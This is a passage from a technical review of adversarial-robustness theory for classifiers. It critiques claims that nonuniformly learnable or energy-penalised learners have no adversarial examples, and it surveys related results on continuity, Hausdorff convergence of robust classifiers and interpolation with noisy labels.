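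Taken literally, the definition is also too strong for any useful learner, because it covers all large training sets, however lopsided. Suppose the target is $-1$ below a threshold and $+1$ above it, and the threshold is either 0.3 or 0.7. A training set that lies entirely below 0.3 has the same labels under both targets, so the learner outputs the same function. If the learner is robust, its outputs on all other large training sets must be close to that function too. It therefore converges to the same function for both thresholds, and that function is wrong for at least one of them. The proof considers only training sets that grow to fill the input space, so restricting the definition to those gives a fairer test of the theorem.

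### The proof, step by step

The proof is short:

1. Take a nonuniform learner and a sequence of training sets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that grows to fill the input space. Let $f_n$ be the function that the learner outputs on $S_n$.
2. The functions $f_n$ converge to a limit, uniformly on every closed and bounded part of the input space.
3. Beyond some $N$, any two of these functions therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input, so the learner is robust.
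4. Suppose that some $f_n$ beyond $N$ has an adversarial example $x$. This $x$ is not in $S_n$, but it is in some later training set $S_m$.
5. Then $f_m$ and $f_n$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x$, which contradicts step 3. So $f_n$ has no adversarial examples.

The whole proof depends on step 2, and the preprint gives no argument for it. Nonuniform learnability bounds only the risk of the learner's output, not the largest difference between two functions.

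Threshold classifiers on $[0,1]$ are a counterexample to step 2. They have VC dimension 1, so they are PAC learnable and therefore also nonuniformly learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if some threshold labels all the data correctly, $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for a learner that minimises training error. For an error rate of at most 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) with 95% probability ($\delta = 0.05$), 369 examples are enough.

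Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, the inputs are spread evenly, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If the learned threshold is 0.5003, the learned and true labels differ by 2 at every input between 0.5 and 0.5003. More examples shorten this interval, but the largest difference remains 2 unless the learned threshold is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero. Two classifiers learned from independent samples also differ by 2 somewhere, so the learner is not robust.

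The step would still fail if the learner output real-valued scores. Risk depends only on the sign of the score, so a learner could double its scores at every other sample size without changing its risk, and the scores would never converge.

The threshold learner refutes the theorem, but it is not very dangerous, because all its errors lie in a narrow region next to the true boundary. The earlier 100-interval example is worse. When all the training labels are $-1$, a learner that minimises training error in that class may output the bad hypothesis, with the mislabelled intervals narrow enough to contain no training examples. Its risk still goes to zero as the sample grows, so it is a nonuniform learner, but its robust risk against perturbations of 0.005 stays at 100%.

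A published impossibility result supports the same conclusion. It concerns "exact-in-the-ball" robust risk, which counts an error when the hypothesis disagrees with the target at the perturbed input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, presents a 2019 theorem by Gourdeau and colleagues that, under this definition, robust learning cannot have the guarantees that PAC learning gives for every distribution at once. The thesis recovers some guarantees by restricting the setting, in part by making the ordinary risk so low that it bounds the robust risk. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the perturbation allowed.

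### What remains of the theorem

A separate problem is that step 5 assumes $f_m$ is right at $x$ merely because $x$ is in its training set. The polynomial learner described above may choose a lower-degree polynomial that gets some training points wrong. Even a learner that fits every label will be wrong at $x$ if the label there is wrong.

With stronger assumptions, the last two steps do work. Suppose that all training labels are correct, that the learner fits each of them with margin at least $\gamma$, and that adding one more correctly labelled example to $S$ never changes the output by more than $e$ at any input, where $e < \gamma$. Take any input $x$ with label $y$, and let $S'$ be $S$ with this example added. Then

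$$y\,A(S)(x) \;\geq\; y\,A(S')(x) - |A(S')(x) - A(S)(x)| \;\geq\; \gamma - e \;>\; 0,$$

so $A(S)$ was already right at $x$ before seeing it. This is the margin argument for sup-norm closeness again, with $A(S')$ in place of the target.

So a learner that fits clean labels and converges in sup norm has no adversarial examples once its sample is large enough. This is true, but it assumes the convergence that was supposed to follow from learnability by Theorem 2.4. If the scores are continuous, there must also be a gap between the inputs labelled $-1$ and those labelled $+1$.

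### The learner that memorises

Barati and colleagues needed an example of a learner that is not robust, and they derived one from an idealised network with infinitely many hidden units. Unit $\omega$ responds to input $x$ with strength $s(x;\omega)$ and has output weight $h(\omega)$, so the score is

$$f(x) = \int h(\omega)\, s(x;\omega)\, d\omega.$$

The learner is again a maximum-margin classifier, but it minimizes $\int h^2$ instead of the sum of squared weights. The solution is $h(\omega) = \sum_n \lambda_n t_n\, s(x_n;\omega)$, where $t_n$ is the label of training input $x_n$ and $\lambda_n$ is how much that example contributes.

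In the extreme case, each unit responds to only one input. The score is then zero except at the training inputs, so the learner has only memorised its data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a memorising learner as their standard example of a consistent learner that is not a nonuniform learner. This learner returns the majority label among stored copies of an input, or a default label if it has stored none.

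This learner is consistent when the possible inputs can be listed. Suppose they are $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and input $k$ has probability $2^{-k}$. After 1,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen input 5, but the probability that it has seen input 20 is only about 0.1%. It eventually learns the label of each input, and its risk goes to zero. But at every stage there are infinitely many inputs it has not seen, and it mislabels those whose true label differs from the default. Its predictions converge pointwise but not uniformly.

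The extreme case is much less convincing as a model of neural networks. With continuous inputs such as images, a new input almost never coincides with a stored one, so the learner gives the default label practically everywhere and fails on ordinary test data too. Barati and colleagues concluded from this case that maximum-margin learners are not nonuniform in general and should therefore be expected to be weak against attacks. But even if Theorem 2.4 were true, it would show only that nonuniform learners are robust, not that all other learners are fragile.

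They also claimed that a robust learner exists for the class of all square-integrable functions, arguing that this class is nonuniformly learnable. Their proof builds the class as a union of finite sums of basis functions, but most square-integrable functions need infinitely many terms. On a bounded region, the class also contains every labelling one could realistically write down. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that no nonuniform learner exists for the class of all labellings of an infinite domain.

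### Complex-differentiable functions and transfer

Barati and colleagues introduced "normal" hypothesis classes to explain why adversarial examples transfer. A class is normal if every consistent learner's output gets close, with high probability, to that learner's output on the whole input space. If the functions' gradients also converge in this way, two networks trained on different samples end up with similar scores and gradients. An attack that follows one network's gradient then takes roughly the same path on the other.

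The gradients are the difficult part of the proof. A sequence of differentiable real functions can converge uniformly to a function that has no derivative anywhere, so two functions can have similar scores without having similar gradients. Training the gradients directly is also impossible, because nobody can label an image with the correct derivative of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel.

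Barati and colleagues therefore moved to complex-differentiable functions of complex variables, a far more restrictive class. If such functions converge uniformly, the limit is also complex-differentiable, and their derivatives converge to the limit's derivatives. Barati and colleagues claimed that the square-integrable functions of this kind form a normal class. The proof again assumes that learners' outputs converge, at least pointwise, but consistency guarantees only that their risk approaches the best possible. The learner that doubles its scores on every other sample size would be a counterexample here too.

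They also used a theorem about pointwise limits of complex-differentiable functions to conclude that a non-robust learner is still robust on a dense open set of inputs. They took this to explain why networks seem robust "almost everywhere". But a dense open set can cover very little of the space. For example, if we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the $k$th with an open interval of length $0.001/2^k$, the union of these intervals is open and dense but covers at most 0.1% of the line from 0 to 1.

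Another difficulty with the account of transfer is that normality explains why two networks might make the same errors, but not why the errors exist. By the margin argument, two networks close enough to a shared limit are both right wherever that limit is right with a margin. So for adversarial examples to keep transferring as the data grow, the shared limit must itself be wrong, or have no margin, at those inputs.

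### Penalising the squared gradient

The remedy proposed in the preprint is to make the learned function as flat as the training labels allow. The Dirichlet energy of a function is its squared gradient added up over the input space $\mathcal{X}$,

$$E[f] = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \|\nabla f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

Theorem 4.2 states that a learner on complex-differentiable functions is robust if it minimises this energy.

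The main illustration uses the unit disc in the complex plane. The label is $+1$ in the right half and $-1$ in the left half, and the 30 training points are equally spaced around the edge. The features are the powers $z^k$, scaled so that each has the same average squared magnitude over the disc. With the ordinary penalty on squared weights, the learned score crosses zero many times around the edge. Penalizing the Dirichlet energy instead removes the extra crossings.

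The integral of $|z^k|^2$ over the disc is $\pi/(k+1)$, which falls as $k$ grows because high powers are nearly zero except close to the edge. The ordinary penalty on $z^{30}$ is therefore only about a fifteenth of the penalty on $z$, although $z^{30}$ oscillates thirty times as fast around the edge. The Dirichlet energy of $z^k$ is $\pi k$, so the new penalty on $z^{30}$ is thirty times the penalty on $z$. As in the two-point example with Chebyshev polynomials, the penalty determines which of the functions that fit the data the learner selects.

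Barati and colleagues also found a way to apply the penalty with little extra computation when the features are fixed in advance. They transform the features so that the sum of squared weights equals the Dirichlet energy, which lets them use ordinary training code. They tested this on the UCI digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with two polynomial classifiers, one using transformed Chebyshev features and the other using ordinary ones. They made adversarial examples on a separate neural network, in a single gradient step, and tested both classifiers on them. The classifier with transformed features was more robust.

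This is modest evidence, because nobody attacked the polynomial classifiers directly, and examples made on a neural network may fail against a polynomial simply because the polynomial has different weak spots. Networks are harder to treat than polynomials. For the idealised network with infinitely many units, Barati and colleagues penalise the energy of the weights $h(\omega)$ as a function of $\omega$, which differs from the energy of the score as a function of the input. Finding those weights means solving a partial differential equation, and they left the implementation to later work.

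### Average slope and worst slope in high dimension

According to the proof of Theorem 4.2, a function with the least total energy also changes as little as possible along every path. This does not follow, because a small total can still be concentrated in a few places.

In one dimension, the energy bounds the worst-case change in the score, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|f(x) - f(y)|^2 \leq |x-y|\,E[f]$. For example, the score $2x - 1$ on $[0,1]$ has energy 4, and any score with that energy can change by at most 0.2 when the input moves by 0.01.

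With more dimensions this protection disappears, because a narrow spike occupies very little volume. Suppose a score on the cube $[0,1]^{10}$ is $-1$ everywhere except on a spike that rises to $+1$ over a radius of 0.01. The slope on the spike is 200, but the spike occupies a ball of volume $2.55 \times 10^{-20}$, so the energy is only about $10^{-15}$. If we divide the cube into $10^{10}$ small cubes with sides of 0.1 and put a spike at the centre of each, the total energy is still only about 0.00001, but an attacker can reach an error from any input by changing each coordinate by at most 0.05.

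The problem is worse for a learner that must fit labelled examples. In the same cube, the sensible classifier $2x_1 - 1$ has energy 4. A constant score with a separate spike for each minority label would fit a million examples with energy of at most about $10^{-9}$, provided the examples are far enough apart. If the hypothesis class contains such functions, minimising the Dirichlet energy again produces memorisation.

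Complex-differentiable functions cannot have isolated spikes in the interior of their domain, because the squared size of the gradient at a point is never more than its average over a disc around that point (or a product of discs, if there are several variables). This protection weakens as the number of variables grows. For $d$ complex variables, each restricted to the unit disc, the squared gradient at a point whose distance from the edge is $R$ in every variable can be up to $R^{-2d}$ times its average over the whole domain. With $R = 0.5$, that factor is 4 for one variable and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for 64 variables, the number of pixels in an 8-by-8 image. There is no bound at the edge, which is where the preprint's suggested encoding of real data, $x \mapsto e^{i\pi x}$, puts every number $x$ between 0 and 1.

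*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) shows that when an attacker may move the input by a small distance $\delta$, the average squared change in the output is about $\delta^2$ times the squared gradient averaged over the data distribution. A low average squared gradient therefore still protects typical inputs against small enough perturbations. In the example with spikes, a perturbation is small enough only if it is too short to reach a spike.

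Dohmatob and Bietti also compare the energy with the steepest slope. For the function $\tfrac12 (u \cdot x)^2$, where $u$ has length 1 and $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, the root-mean-square slope is 1. Among inputs of typical length, about $\sqrt{d}$, the steepest slope is $\sqrt{d}$, or 28 for an image with 784 pixels. They regard this as a reason to prefer the average, since a steep slope that almost no input comes near has little bearing on adversarial examples. That is reasonable for robust risk, which is also an average. But uniform convergence requires control of the worst point, which the energy does not provide.

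Lowering the energy can also increase the test error. Dohmatob and Bietti studied two-layer networks that learn a quadratic target from unlimited data. They divided the squared test error by the target's variance, and the network's energy by the target's energy. In several training regimes, these two ratios add up to 1 in the limit of large networks and many dimensions, so a network can have less energy than the target only by failing to learn part of it. For example, a network with 70% of the target's energy has a squared error equal to 30% of the target's variance.

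Gradient penalties were in use long before the preprint. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) added the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input to the training objective, an idea they trace to Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. In *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) review several penalties on gradients and curvature and conclude that all of them significantly improve robustness. So the preprint's remedy probably helps in practice, even though its theorem fails.

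Where the gradient penalty applies seems to matter a great deal. According to *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), penalising gradients only at the training points is ineffective against adversarial examples, so the method also penalises them at perturbed copies of those points. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) penalises the gradient of the loss, totalled over a neighbourhood of each training input. Its theorem guarantees that when this total goes to zero, the variation of the loss also goes to zero along almost every direction from the input, but an attacker could still look for an exceptional direction. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) has separate penalties for the average and maximum size of the gradient. Only the maximum would bound the worst point, but for defence against attacks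 the method uses just the average, estimated on the training data.

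## Continuous functions and discontinuous classifiers

A neural network computes its score from sums, products and continuous activation functions, so the score is a continuous function of the input. The uniform limit of continuous functions is also continuous. But the correct labelling jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ wherever the two classes touch, so network scores cannot converge to it uniformly. The polynomials in Barati and colleagues' second experiment could not converge uniformly across the step for the same reason.

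In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, revised in 2025, Barati and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this conflict. In 2021 they had blamed a lack of uniform convergence but had not explained it. They now explain that lack by arguing that the best robust classifier may be discontinuous, while networks are continuous.

Barati and colleagues use the same idea to explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the data can make this trade-off unavoidable. Barati and colleagues think the trade-off would disappear if learners could output discontinuous functions, and they suggest training separate models for separate regions of the input space and switching between them.

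### Continuity bias

Barati and colleagues define the continuity bias of a target as the smallest worst-case loss that any continuous function can achieve,

$$\inf_{s \text{ continuous}}\ \sup_x\ \text{loss}(x, s).$$

If this is positive, no sequence of continuous scores can bring the worst-case loss to zero.

The continuity bias is easy to compute for the cross-entropy loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$ used in the paper's classification experiments. Suppose the classes touch at a point where a continuous score equals $c$. Near that point, the loss is about $\log(1+e^{-c})$ on the positive side and $\log(1+e^{c})$ on the negative side. The larger of the two is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A score of zero everywhere has a loss of exactly $\log 2$ everywhere, so the bias is $\log 2$ for every target whose classes touch. If there is a gap between the classes, some continuous score separates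 them with a margin, and multiplying it by ever larger constants sends the worst-case loss to zero, so the bias is zero.

The continuity bias depends only on whether the classes touch. It also doesn't distinguish a good classifier from a useless one, because the zero score, which never assigns a label, achieves the smallest possible worst-case loss.

A much better continuous score has the same worst-case loss. Let $M$ be the decision boundary, $t(x)$ the correct label and $d(x, M)$ the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and take

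$$s(x) = t(x)\, d(x, M).$$

This score goes to zero from both sides of the boundary, so it is continuous, and it has the correct sign at every input off the boundary. Its margin at $x$ equals the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The slope rule that Szegedy and colleagues used then implies that the score makes no error closer to $x$ than the boundary.

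Robust risk depends only on the labels a classifier outputs. Except for inputs exactly on the boundary, this continuous score gives the same labels as the discontinuous target, so giving up continuity improves neither accuracy nor robustness. But continuity does prevent a fixed margin near the point where classes touch. For example, if the boundary is at 0.5, the score at 0.51 is only 0.01.

Networks can approximate this score to any accuracy on a bounded region. If a learned score is within $e$ of this score everywhere, the learned score gives the correct label at every input farther than $e$ from the boundary. Continuous scores can therefore converge uniformly to a target that classifies correctly, even though they can't converge uniformly to the labels.

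### The theorem on complex-differentiable boundaries

Theorem III.1 of *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* seems to contradict this, because it implies that some boundaries have no continuous classifier. The theorem concerns a region $\Omega$ in the space of $n$ complex variables that is a "domain of holomorphy", which roughly means that some complex-differentiable function on $\Omega$ cannot be extended beyond it. Near each of its points, the boundary $M$ must be the set where some locally defined complex-differentiable function is zero. A continuous classifier with boundary $M$ then exists if and only if some complex-differentiable function on all of $\Omega$ is zero exactly on $M$. If $\Omega$ has holes, it may be impossible to combine the local functions into one defined on all of $\Omega$. Barati and colleagues cite a surface in two complex variables and write that no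 continuous function is zero only on that surface.

But the distance to $M$ is always such a function, provided that $M$ is closed in $\Omega$, as the theorem requires. Half of the paper's proof comes close to showing this. Given a global function $f$, that half uses the classifier $|f(x)|\,t(x)$, which works because $|f|$ is continuous and zero exactly on $M$. The distance to $M$ has both properties and doesn't require $f$ to exist.

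The other half of the proof divides a local function $f_k$ by the continuous classifier and treats the quotient as continuous and nonzero. But $f_k$ and the classifier are both zero on $M$, so the quotient may have no limit there. For example, if $f_k(z) = z$ and the classifier's score is $|z|$, the quotient $z/|z|$ has size 1 and points in the direction of $z$, so it has no limit at $z = 0$. The obstruction known from complex analysis applies to functions that must vanish on $M$ in the same way as the local functions do, a much stronger condition than a classifier has to meet.

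The boundaries in the theorem also can't separate two classes in $\Omega$. In the complex plane, the zeros of a nonconstant complex-differentiable function are isolated points, and removing them doesn't split the plane into two regions. With more variables, removing the zeros doesn't split the space either. The zeros can still divide the real inputs inside $\Omega$, as the zero of $z - 0.5$ divides the real line.

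### One model against two

Barati and colleagues did not claim that the theorem settles the question for real data, so they looked for signs of a continuity bias in experiments on four sets of small greyscale images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) and the digits of EMNIST.

They first trained a classifier on ordinary images. It was built from complex-differentiable functions and had an extra output for inputs that fit none of the classes. They then attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and kept the adversarial examples that the classifier put in the extra category as the "hard" set. Only 6% to 9% of the images in that category were ordinary, so they took the overlap between ordinary and adversarial images to be small.

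Next they trained one classifier on ordinary images, one on hard images and one on both, and tested each on new images of both kinds:

| Training images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, hard | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 89.0% | 0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Hard only | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

A classifier that switched between the first two would beat the third by 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points on MNIST, and by 2.7 and 1.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. (The text of the paper gives the MNIST drops as 1% and 3%, which doesn't match its own table.)

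They repeated the comparison with ordinary networks on two-class problems and tested whether the single network's extra loss was above zero on average. The test statistic ranged from 5.21 on Fashion-MNIST to 10.77 on MNIST, above the threshold of 2.54. As a control, they replaced the labels with the output of a random network, which is continuous. The statistic then fell between 1.41 and 2.43, below the threshold on all four datasets.

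The extra loss is probably real, but it may not be due to continuity. The pair of networks has twice as many weights as the single one, each network in the pair has an easier task, and the switch indicates which set an image comes from. With a fixed size and only five passes over the data in the reported settings, a single network would probably do slightly worse at two tasks than two networks do at one each. A single network of twice the size would have been a useful comparison.

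The design also undermines the intended conclusion. Barati and colleagues wanted the two sets to be disjoint so that contradictory labels couldn't explain the result. But if there is a gap between the sets, a function that equals one continuous score on the first set and another on the second is continuous on their union and extends continuously to the whole space. If the sets touch, the distance construction still gives a continuous score with the same labels as the switching classifier. A continuous function can therefore match the pair's accuracy in either case, so the experiment shows only that training didn't find one.

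The control is also weaker than it looks. At the common 5% significance level, the threshold would be about 1.73, and the continuous target would have exceeded it on MNIST (2.10) and EMNIST (2.43). Under the experiment's rules, a positive bias for a continuous target counts as a failure. On CIFAR-10, the experiment failed at the first step because the complex-differentiable classifier reached only 25% accuracy and the attack produced no adversarial examples.

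Barati and colleagues acknowledged that they could not isolate the effects of their modelling choices, and that whether the best robust classifier is continuous remains an open question. They also warned that an attacker with access to both models and the switch could probably evade both.

### How far apart the classes are

Even if continuity did cause errors where classes touch, it could explain ordinary adversarial examples only if the images lay close to such places. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They defined this distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, the same measure used for perturbations in the usual attacks.

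| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Getting these figures required removing a handful of images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN (a duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image). Every remaining distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the attack size, so the balls around them don't overlap.

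For classes at least $2r$ apart, Yang and colleagues give an explicit continuous score. If $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the sets of positive and negative inputs,

$$s(x) = \frac{d(x, X_-) - d(x, X_+)}{2r}.$$

At a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. The score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, so it stays positive at every distance below $r$ from that input. The same argument works for negative inputs.

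If each class consists only of its CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106 for the closest pair of classes. An attack of size 0.031 can lower the margin by at most 0.29, which leaves at least 0.7 throughout the ball. A learned score could therefore be off by almost 0.7 everywhere and still have no adversarial examples near these images. However, *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that close training points with different labels force the score to have a large slope between them. For a margin of 1 at two such points 0.212 apart, the slope must reach at least 9.4 somewhere between them.

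Barati and colleagues replied that accurate continuous classifiers for separate regions may not combine into one continuous classifier for the whole space. They accepted the smoothing argument for regression, where the values of the function matter, but not for classification, where the position of the boundary matters. But the score above is a single formula for every input, not a combination of local classifiers, and the two distances in it are continuous everywhere.

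A more serious limitation is that the measurements cover finite datasets. The smallest distance between classes can only shrink as one adds images, and Yang and colleagues noted that the underlying classes might come arbitrarily close. They argued that such close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. But adversarial examples lie near almost every image that an undefended network classifies correctly, so a few points where classes touch can't explain them.

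A learner may be unable to find a robust continuous classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. The theorem describes a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One coordinate of the input reveals the label, so a simple learner also reaches 100% ordinary accuracy on every distribution in the family. These two facts together don't guarantee that a learner can reach high robust accuracy.

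Yang and colleagues similarly blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy. The most robust networks in their experiments had the gentlest slopes near the data, but they did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that gap.

### Distance between decision boundaries

Sup-norm distance from the labelling is a poor measure of a classifier's quality, because any misplaced boundary gives the maximum error of 2, as with the learned threshold of 0.5003. A more useful quantity is how far the boundary has moved. The Hausdorff distance between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set:

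$$d_H(A, B) = \max\Big\{\sup_{a \in A} d(a, B),\ \sup_{b \in B} d(b, A)\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between boundaries at 0.5 and 0.5003 is 0.0003. Unlike the average error, it is sensitive to tiny pockets of error far from the boundary. If the classifier is also wrong on an interval of width 0.000001 around 0.1, its average error on evenly spread inputs rises by only one in a million, but the Hausdorff distance rises to 0.4.

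Comparing the boundaries alone is not enough, because a classifier that swaps the two labels has exactly the right boundary and is always wrong. It is safer to compare the regions. Suppose the learned and true $+1$ regions are within Hausdorff distance $\eta$ of each other, and so are the two $-1$ regions. An input wrongly labelled $+1$ is then within $\eta$ of the true $+1$ region. Since the input is in the true $-1$ region, the true boundary is at most $\eta$ away. The same argument covers inputs wrongly labelled $-1$, so every error lies within $\eta$ of the true boundary. Both conditions are necessary. For example, cutting a tiny hole in the middle of the $+1$ region barely changes that region in Hausdorff distance but creates errors far from the boundary.

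If an input $x$ is farther than $r + \eta$ from the true boundary, then any $z$ within $r$ of $x$ is farther than $\eta$ from the boundary, so the classifier agrees with the target at both points. The boundary doesn't pass between $x$ and $z$, so the target gives them the same label. Hence $x$ has no adversarial example within $r$.

If the target is always correct, the robust risk is therefore at most the probability of drawing an input within $r + \eta$ of the boundary. With evenly spread inputs, a true threshold of 0.5, a learned threshold of 0.5003 and $r = 0.05$, this bound is 10.06%. The target itself has a robust risk of 10%, because an attacker can push inputs near 0.5 across the true boundary. If the classes are separated by a gap, the robust risk can be zero. With the score that Yang and colleagues constructed, the CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.106 from the boundary. A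 learned classifier could therefore make errors up to 0.07 from the boundary without exposing any of those images to an attack of size 0.031.

### The best robust classifier as the attack shrinks

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) proves convergence in this sense. Morris and Murray assume that the distribution of labelled inputs is known, so there is no training sample. For each attack size $\varepsilon$, they consider the classifier with the lowest robust risk among all possible classifiers, not only those that a network can represent. Without an attacker, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label. They ask whether the best robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

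Earlier results had established this on average: the volume of the region where the two classifiers disagree goes to zero. They could still disagree on thin spikes and small pockets far from the boundary. Morris and Murray assume that each class has a continuous, bounded density and that the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. They show that, on any closed and bounded part of the space, the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' $+1$ regions then goes to zero. They also show that for any $\eta$, once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, all disagreements in that part of the space lie within $\eta$ of the Bayes boundary, which rules out both holes and stray pockets farther away.

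The proof relies on the fact that isolated errors become expensive under attack. Ordinary risk does not change if the classifier is wrong at a single point. Robust risk does, because an attacker can move every input within $\varepsilon$ onto that point. Suppose that $-1$ is the more probable label throughout a ball of radius $2R$, where the class densities, weighted by how common each class is, differ by at least $\delta$. Suppose also that the best robust classifier labels some point near the centre $+1$. The argument then runs as follows, with $d$ for the dimension of the space:

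1. Relabel the ball of radius $R$ as $-1$. This lowers the risk by at least $\delta$ times the volume that had the label $+1$. The cost is a new boundary along the ball's surface, which exposes inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it to attack. This cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since the classifier was already the best possible, the gain can't exceed the cost, so the volume labelled $+1$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.
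2. Divide the outer half of the ball into shells of thickness $2\varepsilon$. There are about $R/4\varepsilon$ of them, so at least one contains a volume labelled $+1$ that is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting along that shell instead costs only this much, so the volume labelled $+1$ inside it is also at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.
3. Each further repetition on a smaller ball gains another factor of $\varepsilon$. After $d$ repetitions the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d+1}$.
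4. The same bounds hold for the region within $\varepsilon$ of the inputs labelled $+1$. But one such input near the centre already puts a whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ into this region, and its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$. For small $\varepsilon$ this is more than step 3 allows, so there can be no such input.

"Small" here means that $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $R\,\delta^{d+1}$. If the difference between the weighted densities has a nonzero slope at the Bayes boundary, $R$ and $\delta$ are both roughly proportional to the distance $\eta$ from the boundary. So $\varepsilon$ must be at most proportional to $\eta^{d+2}$, and the Hausdorff distance is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$.

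This rate guarantees almost nothing in high dimension. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving the bound would require shrinking the attack by a factor of more than $10^{236}$. Morris and Murray expect the true distance to be proportional to $\varepsilon$ itself, and they attribute the weak rate to crude volume estimates in the proof. They also extend the theorem to attackers who succeed only if a random perturbation causes an error with more than a given probability. In that version, the result holds except on sets of zero volume, and nobody has yet proved that a best classifier exists.

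The theorem has limited bearing on the proposal by Barati and colleagues. It describes what happens as the strength of the attack approaches its limit, not as the training sample grows, so it does not imply that a learner facing a fixed attack makes fewer errors with more data. The assumption of continuous densities is also doubtful for images. If natural images vary along only a small share of the available dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, they have no density in the full space.

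The mechanism behind the proof also fails with a finite sample. Robust error on the training set counts only errors within $\varepsilon$ of a training input, so a learner can minimise it and still have pockets of error elsewhere. In the cube $[0,1]^{10}$, if an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.05, the balls around a million training inputs cover at most 0.01% of the volume. Robust training error does not constrain the classifier's labels in the rest of the cube.

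## Learners that fit noisy labels exactly

An interpolating learner fits every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Large neural networks can do this, and even standard datasets contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In many settings, interpolation does little or no harm to accuracy on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting, although statisticians long regarded interpolation as a sign of a bad estimate. This doesn't happen in every setting. According to *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, a standard image network overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on the much larger ImageNet.

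Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that a learner that fits noisy labels exactly can still reach the lowest possible risk. They also proved that any such learner ends up with errors next to every input.

### How a learner can fit wrong labels and stay accurate

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is the simplest interpolating learner. If a random 5% of all labels are wrong, in both the training data and new data, the lowest possible risk is 5%. The nearest-neighbour rule also copies wrong training labels, so its risk approaches $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, as the training set grows. This is the probability that exactly one of the two labels, the copied one or the new one, is wrong.

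Belkin and colleagues avoid this cost by averaging the labels of the $k$ nearest examples, with weights that become infinite as the distance goes to zero. If $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$th nearest example to $x$ and $y_{(i)}$ is its label, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\, y_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{\|x - x_{(i)}\|}{\|x - x_{(k+1)}\|}\right)^{-a},$$

where $a$ is positive and less than half the dimension. At a training example, that example's weight is infinite, so the score equals its label. A short distance away, the other examples outvote it. In the plane, with $a = \tfrac12$ and $k = 100$, a wrong label among 99 correct ones prevails only within about 0.00006 of the distance to the 101st neighbour. That region is about three billionths of the area of the disc that holds the 100 examples.

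If $k$ grows at the right speed with the sample size, this learner is consistent in any dimension. When it estimates a smooth function from noisy values, its average squared error falls at the best rate any estimator can achieve.

### An error next to every input

The theorem on adversarial examples assumes that the inputs fill a closed and bounded region with positive density, and that every input has some chance of receiving the less probable label. Let $f_n$ be an interpolating classifier trained on $n$ examples. For any distance $\varepsilon$, once $n$ is large enough, every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point where $f_n$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The proof is short:

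1. Cover the region with finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Each ball has a positive chance of receiving a training example whose label differs from the Bayes classifier's. Since there are finitely many balls, a large enough sample almost certainly puts such an example in every one.
3. The learner reproduces these labels, so it is wrong at a point in every ball, and every input in that ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the error.

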